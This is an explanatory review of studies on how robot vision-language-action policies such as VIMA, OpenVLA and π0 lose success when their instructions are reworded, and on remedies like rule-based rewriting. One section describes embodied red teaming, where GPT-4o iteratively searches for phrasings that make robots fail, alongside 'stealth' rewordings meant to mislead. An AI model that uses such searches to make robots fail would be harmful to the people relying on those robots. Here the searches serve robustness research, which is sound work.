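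The two main systems differ in what the model outputs. VIMA is a trained model whose instructions can mix words with pictures of objects. It outputs target poses, the positions and orientations at which the arm should pick something up and put it down. Instruct2Act works more like Code as Policies. GPT-3.5 writes a Python program, and two vision models find the objects and match them to words. The researchers modified Instruct2Act to accept instructions written entirely in words, and the results are for this modified version. Its success rate on the simplest task was 65.1% with the original code and 47.4% after the changes.

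### Five kinds of rewording

A language model wrote the new instructions. For the original "Put the red swirl block into the purple container", the February 2024 version gives these examples:

| Kind | What the language model had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Keep the meaning the same | "Place the crimson swirling block inside the violet receptacle" |
| Extension | Keep the meaning but use over 50 words | "Gently insert the vibrant, crimson block adorned with mesmerizing swirling patterns", and so on |
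| Adjective | Replace the words for colours and patterns with long synonyms | A block with a "fiery hue, reminiscent of a crimson sunset" |
| Noun | Replace the words for objects with long synonyms | "Place the vibrant crimson whirligig structure within the lavishly shaded violet receptacle" |
| Stealth | Look the same to a person but mean something different or opposite | "Insert the crimson spiral brick into the lavender receptacle" |

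A stealth rewording is not meant to be a paraphrase. If it asks for something different from the original instruction, a robot that follows it correctly is counted as failing. An intermediate version of the paper dropped stealth rewordings.

The other kinds of rewording overlap. The language model was supposed to leave colours alone when rewording nouns, but in the example it changed "red" to "vibrant crimson". The sentence about the "crimson swirling block" appears once as a simple rewording and once as an adjective rewording. In another example, a "red pallet" became a "crimson palette", which is a different object. Comparing the kinds therefore reveals little about whether nouns or adjectives matter more.

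For the intermediate version, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each rewording carried the same information as the original. On the simplest task, it accepted 79% of the simple rewordings, but only 13% of the adjective ones and 9% of the noun ones. It may have been too strict, since a person could work out what most of the ornate descriptions mean. Even so, the results for adjective and noun rewordings are weaker evidence of sensitivity to paraphrase than the results for simple rewordings.

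### Results by task

The February 2024 version of the paper gives the most detailed breakdown available of results by kind of rewording. In the visual manipulation task, the robot puts one object into another. In the scene understanding task, it moves the objects with a given texture into a container of a given colour. In the rearranging task, it copies an arrangement shown in a picture. The paper reports 150 runs for each result, with up to five tries per run.

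| Success rate (%) | VIMA, manipulation | VIMA, scene | VIMA, rearranging | Instruct2Act, manipulation | Instruct2Act, scene | Instruct2Act, rearranging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
| Simple | 88.0 | 99.3 | 65.3 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| Extension | 82.0 | 98.7 | 30.7 | 21.1 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| Adjective | 83.3 | 98.7 | 70.7 | 43.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
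| Noun | 82.7 | 96.7 | 57.3 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Stealth | 86.7 | 100.0 | 55.3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Even simple rewordings lowered VIMA's performance by 12 percentage points on manipulation and 34 on rearranging. One failure followed a change from "green and blue stripe letter R" to "letter R with green and blue stripes". On the manipulation task, the differences between kinds of rewording are too small to rank them. The 6-point gap between 88% and 82% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

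In Wu and colleagues' tests of VIMA, rewording barely affected scene understanding, which they call the more text-dependent task, and did the most damage to rearranging, which they call the more visual one. These results suggest the opposite of their conclusion that rewording does more harm on tasks that rely heavily on the text. The rearranging instruction consists of "Rearrange to this" and a picture, so a rewording replaces almost all of the familiar text, and a 50-word version surrounds the picture with words VIMA had rarely or never seen in that role. The instruction contains no adjective describing an object, so it is unclear what the adjective rewordings changed.

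VIMA was more sensitive to rewording when the objects were unfamiliar. On manipulation tasks with objects and textures absent from its training, it still succeeded 99.3% of the time with the original wording. Simple rewordings reduced this to 79.3% and noun rewordings to 64.7%, compared with 88.0% and 82.7% for familiar objects.

Instruct2Act's success rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points on manipulation, 27 on scene understanding and 21 on rearranging. Because its starting rates were low, these are relative falls of 40%, 68% and 92%. The number of runs behind these rates is uncertain, because 150 runs would not always give a whole number of successes. A rate of 47.4% would require 71.1 successes, and a rate of 37.5%, which appears in the March 2025 version, would require 56.25.

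A third early system, KnowNo, gave an LLM a written description of three bowls and three blocks. Its success rate fell from 44% to 32% with adjective rewordings and to 15.3% with noun rewordings, while simple and extended rewordings made little difference. KnowNo normally asks a person for help when it is unsure, but the researchers had it choose the most probable action instead, so the results don't show how often it would have asked for help with a word like "whirligig".

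Blurring the image did not affect how well VIMA manipulated objects, because the simulator gives it their exact outlines. But rotating the image by up to 10° cut its success rate from 100% to 2%. Instruct2Act has to find the objects itself from the image, and blurring reduced its success rate from 47.4% to 11.9%.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. VIMA succeeded in 89.1% of manipulation runs on average when the researchers combined rewording with image noise, compared with 84.5% for rewording alone. Noise is unlikely to have helped it interpret the instruction, so the 4.6-point gap probably reflects variation between runs.

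### Three pairs of headline figures

The paper's abstract has reported different average drops over time, all in percentage points despite the % signs.

| Version | Figures | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 21.2 and 30.2 | Changes to wording and changes to images |
| Intermediate | 19.4 and 29.1 | Changes to wording and changes to images, for VIMA on four tasks |
| March 2025 | 22.2 and 14.6 | VIMA and Instruct2Act |

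The figures of 22.2 and 14.6 are therefore averages for the two systems, not the effects of wording and vision. In the March 2025 results, rewording alone lowered the success rate by an average of 19.3 points for VIMA and 15.0 for Instruct2Act. VIMA thus lost 23% of its successes and Instruct2Act lost 54%. Instruct2Act looks more robust in points only because it started from about 28%, whereas VIMA started from about 84%.

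The tests also changed between versions. The intermediate version replaced the rearranging task with two others, used only VIMA and limited image rotation to 2°, so its lower averages are not evidence that the systems had become more robust. Averaging the drops for both systems over the three tasks in the February results reproduces the 21.2 for wording but gives 31.7 for images instead of 30.2, so the paper's figure for images must come from a different averaging method or an error.

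That version also tested a repair in which a GPT-based agent, given 30 examples of original and reworded instructions, tried to restore the original wording before VIMA acted. VIMA then succeeded in 86% to 92% of runs, compared with 98% when it received the original instructions. The examples came from the same task and used the same kinds of rewording, which made restoration easier than it would be for a request from an unfamiliar user.

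### Four mismatches and accumulating errors

Wu and colleagues attribute failures to four mismatches:

- **Text and image:** the model does not connect "crimson whirligig" with the red block in the picture.
- **Text and action:** the words lead to the wrong movement, such as picking up the container instead of the block.
- **Perception and world:** the image misrepresents the scene, for instance because the camera has tilted.
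- **Model and action:** the model's output does not produce the movement that the task requires.

The experiments change the text or the image and record whether the task succeeds. Rewording can cause either of the two text mismatches, but the success rate doesn't show which one occurred. Asking the model to point to the named object before moving would help distinguish them. The altered images test the mismatch between perception and world. No experiment isolates the mismatch between model and action, because none varies the model's output while keeping the inputs fixed.

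The paper also argues that small errors add up over a long task, and it expresses the growth as δT², where δ is the chance of an error at each step and T is the number of steps. This cannot be the probability of failure, since a 5% error rate over 20 steps would give 0.05 × 20² = 20. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − δ)^T

Over 20 steps, an error rate of 1% gives an 18% chance of at least one error, and a rate of 5% gives 64%.

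The expression δT² instead limits the average number of wasted steps when errors persist. Suppose the arm knocks the block off the table and every step from then on is wasted. The chance that this has happened by step t is at most δt. Adding these chances from step 1 to step T shows that the average number of wasted steps is at most δT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than δT². For a 5% error rate and 20 steps, δT² gives a limit of 20 wasted steps, the tighter formula gives 10.5, and the actual average is about 7.8.

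Neither calculation describes a misread instruction well. The model receives the same words at every step, so if it takes "whirligig" to mean the wrong object once, it will probably do so again. Its errors are therefore far from independent, and one misreading can make even a one-step task fail.

The intermediate version included a longer task, in which the arm had to move an object through several containers in order and then put it back. Rewording cut VIMA's average success rate from 48% to 11%. The rewordings tended to leave out essential steps, which could explain the drop even if errors did not accumulate.

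### Everyday phrasings that fail

People rarely use ornate descriptions such as "whirligig structure" in ordinary requests. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for more natural instructions that still cause failures. Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses, but the main tests here use ordinary tasks the robot has been trained to do.

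Their method gives GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "open_drawer", and asks for instructions that would challenge the robot's understanding of language. The robot tries them in simulation. The instructions it fails to carry out go back into the prompt as examples, and GPT-4o writes a new set. GPT-4o never sees the benchmark's instructions, so the ones it writes can differ from the benchmark's wording more than ordinary paraphrases do. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to rephrase the benchmark instructions.

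They tested 3D-Diffuser, a policy that generates movements by diffusion, on the simulated benchmarks CALVIN and RLBench. They also tested OpenVLA on picking up a Coke can in SIMPLER.

| Success rate (%) | Benchmark wording | Rephrased benchmark wording | Instructions from the red-teaming method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, CALVIN | 90 | 66.9 | 53 |
| 3D-Diffuser, RLBench | 79 | Not stated | 3 |
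| OpenVLA, Coke can | 76.0 | Not tested | 30.8 |

The red-teaming instructions produce drops of 37, 76 and 45 percentage points, or 41%, 96% and 59% in relative terms. The rephrased instructions are the closest test of ordinary paraphrase, and they lower 3D-Diffuser's rate by about 23 points. The paper gives the model's starting rate as 92% in one place, which would make the drop 25 points.

One of the failing instructions was "Pick up the blue cube from the surface", which Karnik and colleagues describe as common in daily use. They don't report its success rate. They do report rates for the worst instruction in each of several CALVIN tasks:

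| Task | Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" | 0% |
| Move the slider right | "Drag the adjustable slider all the way to the right" | 3.1% |
| Push the red block right | "Shift the red cube so it is positioned further right" | 6.3% |
| Turn off the LED | "Find the light source and suppress its glow" | 9.5% |

Karnik and colleagues link the failures to several features that CALVIN's instructions lack, including rare words, adverbs, extra steps and phrases that treat the robot as a person. They did not vary these features separately. The drawer instruction contains both "gently" and "towards yourself", so it is unclear which one mattered.

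Some of the generated instructions also call for a different result from the one the task requires. The paper's table lists "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" under a task that requires pushing something into the drawer, so a robot that followed the instruction would fail. The paper's text, however, assigns the same instruction to the task of opening the drawer. In the Coke can test, one instruction that OpenVLA failed on mentioned only grasping the can, but success required picking it up. GPT-4o was supposed to keep the instructions faithful to the task, and the paper reports no separate check by people.

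Because the instructions were designed to find failures, these rates also do not estimate performance with typical users. This applies even to OpenVLA and RLBench. For those two, the researchers used the first set of instructions without feeding failures back, but the prompt had already asked for difficult instructions. OpenVLA's starting rate comes from only 25 attempts and has a margin of error of about 17 points, but the drop of 45 points is too large to be explained by that error.

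Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in the instructions that OpenVLA failed to carry out. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Navigate to the table and lift the can without knocking it over". The starting positions may partly explain this, since each instruction was written for one position and OpenVLA failed in about a quarter of the positions even with the original wording. Repeating every instruction from every position would separate the effect of wording from the effect of starting position.

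GR-1, a policy that had also learned from a large collection of videos, often failed on instructions that 3D-Diffuser had failed on. It handled the rephrased instructions better, which Karnik and colleagues attribute to its more varied training. Failures can also have physical side effects. When asked to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place, 3D-Diffuser made at least one object fall off the table.

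All of these systems, including the original OpenVLA, predate current VLAs, so the rates are not estimates for the robots of 2026. Researchers have since tested newer models by changing single words in the instructions and by checking whether the models use the instructions at all.

Karnik and colleagues propose adding instructions that a policy fails on to its training, but they did not test this. Their results on the two benchmarks support the idea indirectly. CALVIN has about 15 instructions per task, written by people, while RLBench has three to six per task, built from templates. 3D-Diffuser kept more than half of its successes on CALVIN and almost none on RLBench. But the benchmarks also contain different tasks, so a better test would be to train the same policy on the same tasks, first with few wordings and then with many.

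## One-word changes that make or break a task

*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) compared instructions that differ by a single edit, such as one noun, an added colour or a capital letter. These comparisons can show how small a change is enough to make a robot fail, which Wu and colleagues' tests can't because their rewordings changed many words at once. On one simulated task, a robot turned on a stove in all 50 attempts when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 when it was "switch on the hot plate".

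### The models and their tasks

Watts and Cui tested two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. They trained neither model themselves.

Watts and Cui used a version of π0 that Fang, Zhang and colleagues had finetuned in *From Intention to Execution* (2025) on BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations with a real tabletop arm. The training included several phrasings of each task to make the model less sensitive to wording. Watts and Cui ran it on 20 tasks in the SIMPLER benchmark, including putting a carrot on a plate. Four came with the benchmark, and they built the other 16 from its parts. They count a task as familiar if every noun in its instruction appears in the training instructions. Eight of the 20 qualify.

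Physical Intelligence had finetuned π0.5 on 40 of LIBERO's 130 tasks. The other 90 served as the unfamiliar ones.

### Finding pairs that differ by one edit

Watts and Cui first had a language model reword each task in many ways. They then asked a language model to propose sets of phrases that differ by one edit. With π0 controlling the robot, they tested each phrase 72 times, three times from each of 24 starting arrangements. With π0.5, they tested each phrase once from each of 50 arrangements. They used the same arrangements and random seeds for every phrase in a set, so no phrase had easier starting positions than another.

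They kept a set if the gap between its best and worst phrase was statistically significant at the 5% level. For π0.5, the gap also had to be at least 18 percentage points. They report 26 sets for π0, and 15 for π0.5 after removing eight others by hand.

| Model | Edit | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" to "switch on the hot plate" | 100% to 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" to "turn on the stove" | 100% to 6% |
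| π0.5 | "plate" to "dish" | −56 points |
| π0 | "plate" to "dish" | −19 points |
| π0 | "eggplant" to "purple eggplant", moving it onto a sponge | 8% to 69% |
| π0 | "eggplant" to "purple eggplant", on another task | −30 points |
| π0 | Adding "black" to "keyboard" | +42 points |
| π0 | Adding "yellow" to "plate" | −22 points |
| π0.5 | Adding "black" to "bowl" | −20 points |

Unusual wording can't explain all of these results. "Turn on the stove" was the phrase that failed, even though it is plainer than "fire up the stove" and LIBERO uses it as an instruction.

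Specific everyday names generally worked better than category words such as "can", "drink" or "thing". The success rate with "pepsi" was 39 points higher than with "soda", although the training data never mentioned Pepsi, and 44 points higher than with "Pepsi". The capital letter does not change what a person is asking for, and Watts and Cui suggest that the model is sensitive to tokens rather than words.

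In the SIMPLER tasks, adding a colour tended to help with nouns that were missing from the training instructions and hurt with nouns that were present. In LIBERO, it only hurt. The effect could vary even for the same adjective and object, as adding "purple" to "eggplant" helped on one task and hurt on another.

### Are the swings larger than chance?

Watts and Cui used a two-proportion z test, which divides the difference between two success rates by the typical size of a chance difference. With n attempts per phrase and an average success rate of p, the formula is:

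z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For 100% against 2% with 50 attempts each, p is 0.51 and z is 0.98 / 0.1, or about 9.8. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so chance can't plausibly explain this difference.

Smaller swings are weaker evidence because Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs for π0.5 and did not correct for the number of tests. They acknowledge that a 5% test would flag about 21 of those pairs even if wording never mattered. A strict correction divides 5% by 426, which raises the threshold for z to about 3.85. With 50 attempts per phrase and success rates near 50%, a swing then has to be about 38 points to be statistically significant.

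Both stove swings pass this stricter test, as do π0.5's 56-point loss with "dish", the 61-point gain with "purple" and the 44-point gain with "pepsi". The swings of about 20 points pass only if the success rates are close to 0% or 100%. The paper doesn't state how many pairs the π0 search covered, so the right correction for that model is unknown.

Among pairs from the tasks π0.5 was finetuned on, 44% showed a significant swing. Chance would produce only 5%, so the 21 expected false alarms cannot explain the whole pattern. Among pairs from unfamiliar tasks, 5% showed a significant swing, which matches the chance rate. Individual swings on those tasks may still be real, but the overall count is not evidence that they are.

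Watts and Cui removed eight sets by hand, which involved some judgement. A LIBERO scene can contain several objects that fit a word like "bottle", and a robot that picks the wrong one has received an unclear request. They therefore removed a set when its ambiguous phrase did worst and kept it when that phrase did best. This makes the remaining examples fairer tests of wording, but the number 15 depends on which phrases they judged ambiguous.

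Like the red-teaming failures that Karnik and colleagues found, these swings come from a deliberate search and don't show what happens with a typical request. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested π0.5 with ordinary paraphrases on the four main groups of LIBERO tasks. Its success rate fell by 7.2 points on LIBERO-Goal and showed no clear fall on the other three. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found π0.5 comparatively insensitive to abstract rephrasing, though it reacted strongly to words for directions. Rewording a request to π0.5 would therefore usually make little difference, but using "hot plate" could make almost every attempt fail.

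### Searching for the best phrase

A robot that fails on an unfamiliar task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need the instruction worded differently. Watts and Cui tried to distinguish these explanations by finding the best phrase for each task.

A vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings of the task, and the robot attempted the task with each one. Using the scores, the model then wrote 16 more, and it repeated this step once for a total of 48. For π0, the robot made 36 attempts with each phrase.

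Picking the top score from 48 phrases would normally exaggerate the benefit. If every phrase had a true success rate of 25%, the best one would still score around 41% in 36 attempts by chance. Watts and Cui therefore retested each winning phrase 12 times from each of 24 arrangements. The improvement was the same in the six arrangements they had not used to select the phrases, so it was not due only to chance.

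Watts and Cui compared the benchmark's wording with the best phrase for each of the 12 SIMPLER tasks they had set aside for their final tests, five familiar and seven unfamiliar. With the benchmark's wording, π0 did 21 points better on the familiar tasks than on the unfamiliar ones. With the best phrases, the gap shrank to 3 points. They conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalize is a problem of phrasing.

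The result shows that π0 could often perform the unfamiliar tasks. The size of the effect is less certain because it comes from so few tasks. If success rates typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the margin of error on a gap between five tasks and seven others would be about 23 points. The familiar tasks may also have had less room to improve, since better wording can't fix a poor grasp. A user can't find the best phrase this way, because the search took about 1,700 attempts per task.

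For π0.5, Watts and Cui also tested deliberately convoluted rewordings.

| Success rate of π0.5 (%) | Benchmark wording | Convoluted wording | Best phrase found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks it was finetuned on | 97 | 47 | 99 |
| 18 other tasks | 52 | 48 | 66 |

Convoluted wording lowered success by 50 points on the finetuned tasks and had no measurable effect on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that the model responds to language only where it has been trained to. This fits findings from LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two altered versions of the benchmark, that robots can ignore instructions altogether. But the best phrases raised success on the other tasks by 14 points, so the model's behaviour there must depend on the wording to some extent.

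### Training on more phrasings

The usual remedy is to train a model on the same demonstrations with many different instructions. Karnik and colleagues' results suggested that this might help, but their benchmarks also differed in their tasks. Li and colleagues kept the tasks the same. They trained the original OpenVLA further on ten LIBERO tasks with 210 phrasings, and gave a second copy the same amount of training with only the original ten instructions.

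| Success rate of OpenVLA (%) | Original wording | Paraphrases from the varied training | Paraphrases kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Further training, original wording | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Further training, varied phrasings | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Rewording lowered the untouched model's score by 38 points but had no measurable effect on the model trained on varied phrasings. A second copy, given extra training without the varied phrasings, still lost 32 points, so the improvement came from the phrasings and not from the extra training. The improvement also carried over to polite requests and other phrasings that the model had not seen. The training took about an hour.

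These results are for ten tasks the model had already learned, and an LLM wrote all the paraphrases. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 test paraphrases changed the task, but leaving them out made little difference to the results.

The same remedy, training on rephrased instructions, was much less complete for π0. When Fang and colleagues replaced the verbs in its instructions with less common ones, the success rate of the ordinary finetuned model fell from 47.6% to 38.5%. The model trained on rephrasings did better with both wordings, but its success rate fell by at least as much, from 56.6% to 45.1%. It also lost 29.2 points when the instruction described an object by its appearance ("a purple object" for an eggplant) and 22.2 points when the instruction mentioned objects to leave alone. Handling those two changes takes more than recognizing a synonym, which may be why extra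 phrasings didn't remove the problem.

Watts and Cui used this version of π0 and found that the varied training improved its success rate on naturally worded requests by about 4 points, a relative gain of 20%. Its success rate still swung by up to 61 points. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller benefit on familiar SIMPLER tasks with difficult instructions, where the varied training raised π0's success rate from 41.5% to 44%.

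In *In-Context VLA* (2026), robustness to paraphrase improved with the number of phrasings up to about 24, then levelled off. Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, trained a robot model to follow Greek instructions and found that seven phrasings per task halved the loss from unfamiliar wording. However, the success rate with Greek instructions varied by 31.6 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. If only one run of each kind is compared, a difference in success could therefore come from the seed rather than the phrasings.

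### Turning test results into rules

Watts and Cui propose a remedy that leaves the robot model unchanged and rewrites the user's request instead. It has three steps.

1. **Score phrasings.** A vision-language model writes seven natural and two convoluted rephrasings of each practice task. Eight of these tasks run in the simulator, where the robot attempts each phrase 36 times. For 208 others that can't run there, the score is how closely the robot model's gripper commands match those in a recorded demonstration.
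2. **Write the rules.** Claude reads the scored phrases and writes 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep "plate" and not use "dish", and another changes "onto" to "on".
3. **Rewrite the request.** Before the robot moves, an LLM rewrites the instruction according to the rules. It also receives notes on the scene that another model has written from the first camera image. The robot then works from the new wording for the whole attempt.

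With these rules, "put the carrot onto the dish" would probably become "put the carrot on the plate". The rewriting happens only once, so it delays the start but doesn't slow the robot's movements. Preparing the notes takes about 2.5 seconds, and rewriting takes about 10 seconds with Claude, 17 with Gemini, or one to two with a small model that runs locally.

The gripper score is only a rough substitute for real attempts. Within a task, its correlation with the success rate was 0.54, so it accounts for less than a third of the variation. Watts and Cui could score most of the tasks from π0's training data only this way, which they think may explain why rules based on those tasks worked less well than rules based on other tasks.

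According to the paper, none of the 12 final test tasks contributed to the rules. The paper also gives the number of practice tasks as 228, but the 8 and 208 it describes add up to 216. The difference equals the number of final test tasks. This is probably a counting slip, but it matters because the claim that the rules work on new tasks depends on keeping the practice and test tasks separate.

### How much the rules helped

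For the final test, Watts and Cui collected requests from a language model and from their acquaintances, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. The 37 responses, from people aged 11 to 85, provided 363 different phrases.

The paper reports relative gains. The percentage-point gains shown here are those relative gains multiplied by the starting rates, for the best type of rules with Claude as the rewriter.

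| Requests to π0 | Success without rewriting | Success with rules | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted (72 phrases) | 24.5% | 30.9% | 6.4 | 26.0% |
| Written by people (363) | 23.0% | 28.0% | 5.0 | 21.7% |
| Natural, written by a model (186) | 26.0% | 31.3% | 5.3 | 20.5% |

Gemini and the small local model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced similar gains of about 4 to 6.5 points. Most of the gain came on tasks with unfamiliar nouns. With the rules, about seven in ten attempts still failed.

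π0 succeeded slightly less often on requests people wrote in their own words than on deliberately convoluted ones. It succeeded 36.1% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions. With people's requests, success fell by about 13 points, and the rules recovered about 5 of them.

Only part of this gain came from the rules. Watts and Cui also had the LLMs rewrite requests using one general instruction instead of the rules. Judging by their figures for requests written by people, this simpler rewriting accounts for about 2 of Claude's 5 points and the rules for the other 3. For natural requests written by a model, the rules added only about 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. The rules helped most with convoluted requests, where the simpler rewriting didn't help at all.

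The paper's test indicates that the overall gains are unlikely to be due to chance. If the rules had no effect, each request would be as likely to do worse after rewriting as better. The test therefore flips the signs of the changes at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average change is as large as the real one. For requests written by people, the probability of a change that large was below 0.0001. But the test treats 363 phrases as independent evidence, even though they describe only 12 tasks and many phrases for the same task may turn into nearly the same rewrite. The result is convincing for these 12 tasks but much less certain for new ones.

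On LIBERO, rewriting the instructions raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten finetuned tasks that Watts and Cui had set aside, removing about two-thirds of the failures. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the rewriting rules made no measurable difference.

Most of the LIBERO gain may come from replacing a single noun. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" gained 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrases, or 2 points averaged over all 200. The total gain, averaged over both groups of tasks, was about 2.1 points. The rules were not based on the test tasks, but this change involves an object that had already caused problems in the practice tasks.

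### Why one rule doesn't suit every task

When Watts and Cui required each LIBERO rule to hold on every task, the rules changed few instructions and did not improve performance. They got the improvement only when they asked for rules that help on average. Such rules will make some requests worse. For example, a rule to add "purple" would hurt one of the two eggplant tasks.

Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, found a similar limit in another kind of robot model. World-action models generate movements together with predictions of what the cameras will see next. Abbas and colleagues tested three of them in 864 simulated attempts, using pairs of instructions with the same goal. In one pair, both instructions told the robot to move a mustard bottle, but they ended differently:

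- "so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box"
- "so that the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle"

Two differently worded instructions ask the robot to move the mustard to the same place. Across the three models, the first wording succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts and the second in 2. Averaged over all the tasks, describing the position of the object to be moved worked better by 12.2 points, but the other wording worked better for placing a cube behind a bowl. Abbas and colleagues therefore conclude that the average is not a reliable guide for every instruction.

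### Checking phrases and movements at every step

CoVer, a system from Kwok and colleagues, chooses how to word a request without needing fixed rules. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model writes eight versions of the request. At each decision, the robot model proposes five short movements for each version, and a separate verifier model scores how well each movement fits the user's original request. CoVer picks the version with the highest average score, then carries out that version's highest-scoring movement.

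Kwok and colleagues report that CoVer raised the success rate of a π0 trained on rephrasings from 44% to 65.5% on familiar SIMPLER tasks. But Watts and Cui found that CoVer did worse on their 12 tasks than leaving the request unchanged.

| Success rate of π0 (%) | Request unchanged | CoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Convoluted requests | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| Natural requests, written by a model | 26.0 | 22.8 |
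| Benchmark wording | 36.1 | 26.4 |

Kwok and colleagues counted an attempt as a success as soon as the robot met the goal, whereas Watts and Cui checked the scene at the end. Watts and Cui report that using the other measure didn't change their conclusion. They also reproduced CoVer's published results with the verifier switched off, so a basic set-up error is unlikely. But the two studies used different tasks and phrases, and the verifier may not work as well on Watts and Cui's. Both papers compare a rival method with their own, so an independent test on the same tasks would be more informative.

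Checking at every step also takes longer. On one graphics card, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce and check one movement and 873 milliseconds for a batch of 32, so a batch of 40 would take longer.

Li and colleagues tried a simpler method without a verifier. At every step, OpenVLA proposed a movement for each of several paraphrases, and the system chose the movement closest to all the others. The robot succeeded in 53.2% of attempts with three paraphrases, 47.6% with one, and 85.6% with the training instruction. If most of the paraphrases lead the model to propose the wrong movement, this method can't reliably pick the right one.

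On a physical robot, CoVer raised the success rate by 30 points on one task and 60 on another. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) also tested rewording on hardware, using a trained model that chooses what to tell the robot. That model raised the success rate of a VLA called MolmoAct2 by 36.7 points in a cube-sorting test with 30 trials. Watts and Cui tested their rules on two models in simulation and name real robots as the next step.

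## Robots that pass rewording tests by ignoring the instruction

A robot that makes the same memorised movement for every instruction will also make it when the instruction is reworded. If every training scene with a carrot and a plate ended with the carrot on the plate, the robot can choose the movement from the camera image alone. Repetitive training data makes this shortcut easy to learn. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training sets to be linguistically unique. A steady success rate under paraphrase can therefore mean either that the robot handles both wordings or that it ignores the instruction.

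Other instructions can distinguish these two cases. Suppose the table also holds a spoon and a towel, and the robot has learned to put the spoon on the towel.

| Instruction, same scene | Robust policy | Policy sensitive to wording | Policy that ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "put the carrot on the plate" | Carrot on plate | Carrot on plate | Carrot on plate |
| Paraphrase: "set the carrot down on the plate" | Carrot on plate | Often fails | Carrot on plate |
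| Nonsense: "xxx" | No reason to choose the carrot | No reason to choose the carrot | Carrot on plate |
| Another task: "put the spoon on the towel" | Spoon on towel | Spoon on towel | Carrot on plate |

A test that uses only the original instruction and a paraphrase can't distinguish a robust policy from one that ignores the instruction. Replacing the instruction with nonsense helps, but the result is hard to interpret because a VLA always outputs some movement and cannot signal that it did not understand. Even a policy that normally follows instructions may fall back on a familiar movement. Li and colleagues, who trained OpenVLA on varied phrasings, therefore prefer to substitute another task's instruction, which is fluent and familiar. If the robot still puts the carrot on the plate, it did not need the original instruction to do so.

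### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The simulated arm still followed nearly the same path, grasped the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket.

They also kept the instruction the same and changed the scene. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the spot empty, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Grasping an absent bottle is hallucinated physical reasoning. Here, a memorised movement seems to cause both this error and the indifference to wording.

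These demonstrations cover one task, and the paper gives no success rates for nonsense instructions. They show that a policy can disregard its instruction, but not how often this happens.

The paper reports measurements for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. Performance nearly collapsed for all three when the task changed slightly, even if the new task combined familiar parts. Zhou and colleagues call the models' apparent stability under rewording "illusory robustness" and attribute it largely to overfitting. In their introduction, however, they say the models are severely sensitive to even minimal paraphrasing. Both statements could be true of different cases, since they also report that the effect of rewording varied between models and groups of tasks. The released test gives separate scores for rewording and changed tasks, as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*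 (2026) describes, so readers can at least compare the two.

### Ten models with rewritten instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available VLAs under seven kinds of change, including a new camera position, different lighting and instructions that an LLM had made longer or more complex. OpenVLA-OFT is the 2025 revision of OpenVLA.

| Model | Original instructions (%) | Rewritten instructions (%) | Drop in points | Relative loss |
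|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 49.7 | 65% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 44% |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 33.2 | 35% |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 23.4 | 25% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 22.2 | 26% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | 95.3 | 73.2 | 22.1 | 23% |
| Nora | 87.9 | 67.0 | 20.9 | 24% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 80.1 | 17.4 | 18% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 15.6 | 16% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task groups | 97.6 | 83.6 | 14.0 | 14% |

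Rewording the instructions lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, the second smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. Moving the camera lowered them by about 62 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models are largely insensitive to language and tend to ignore instructions completely.

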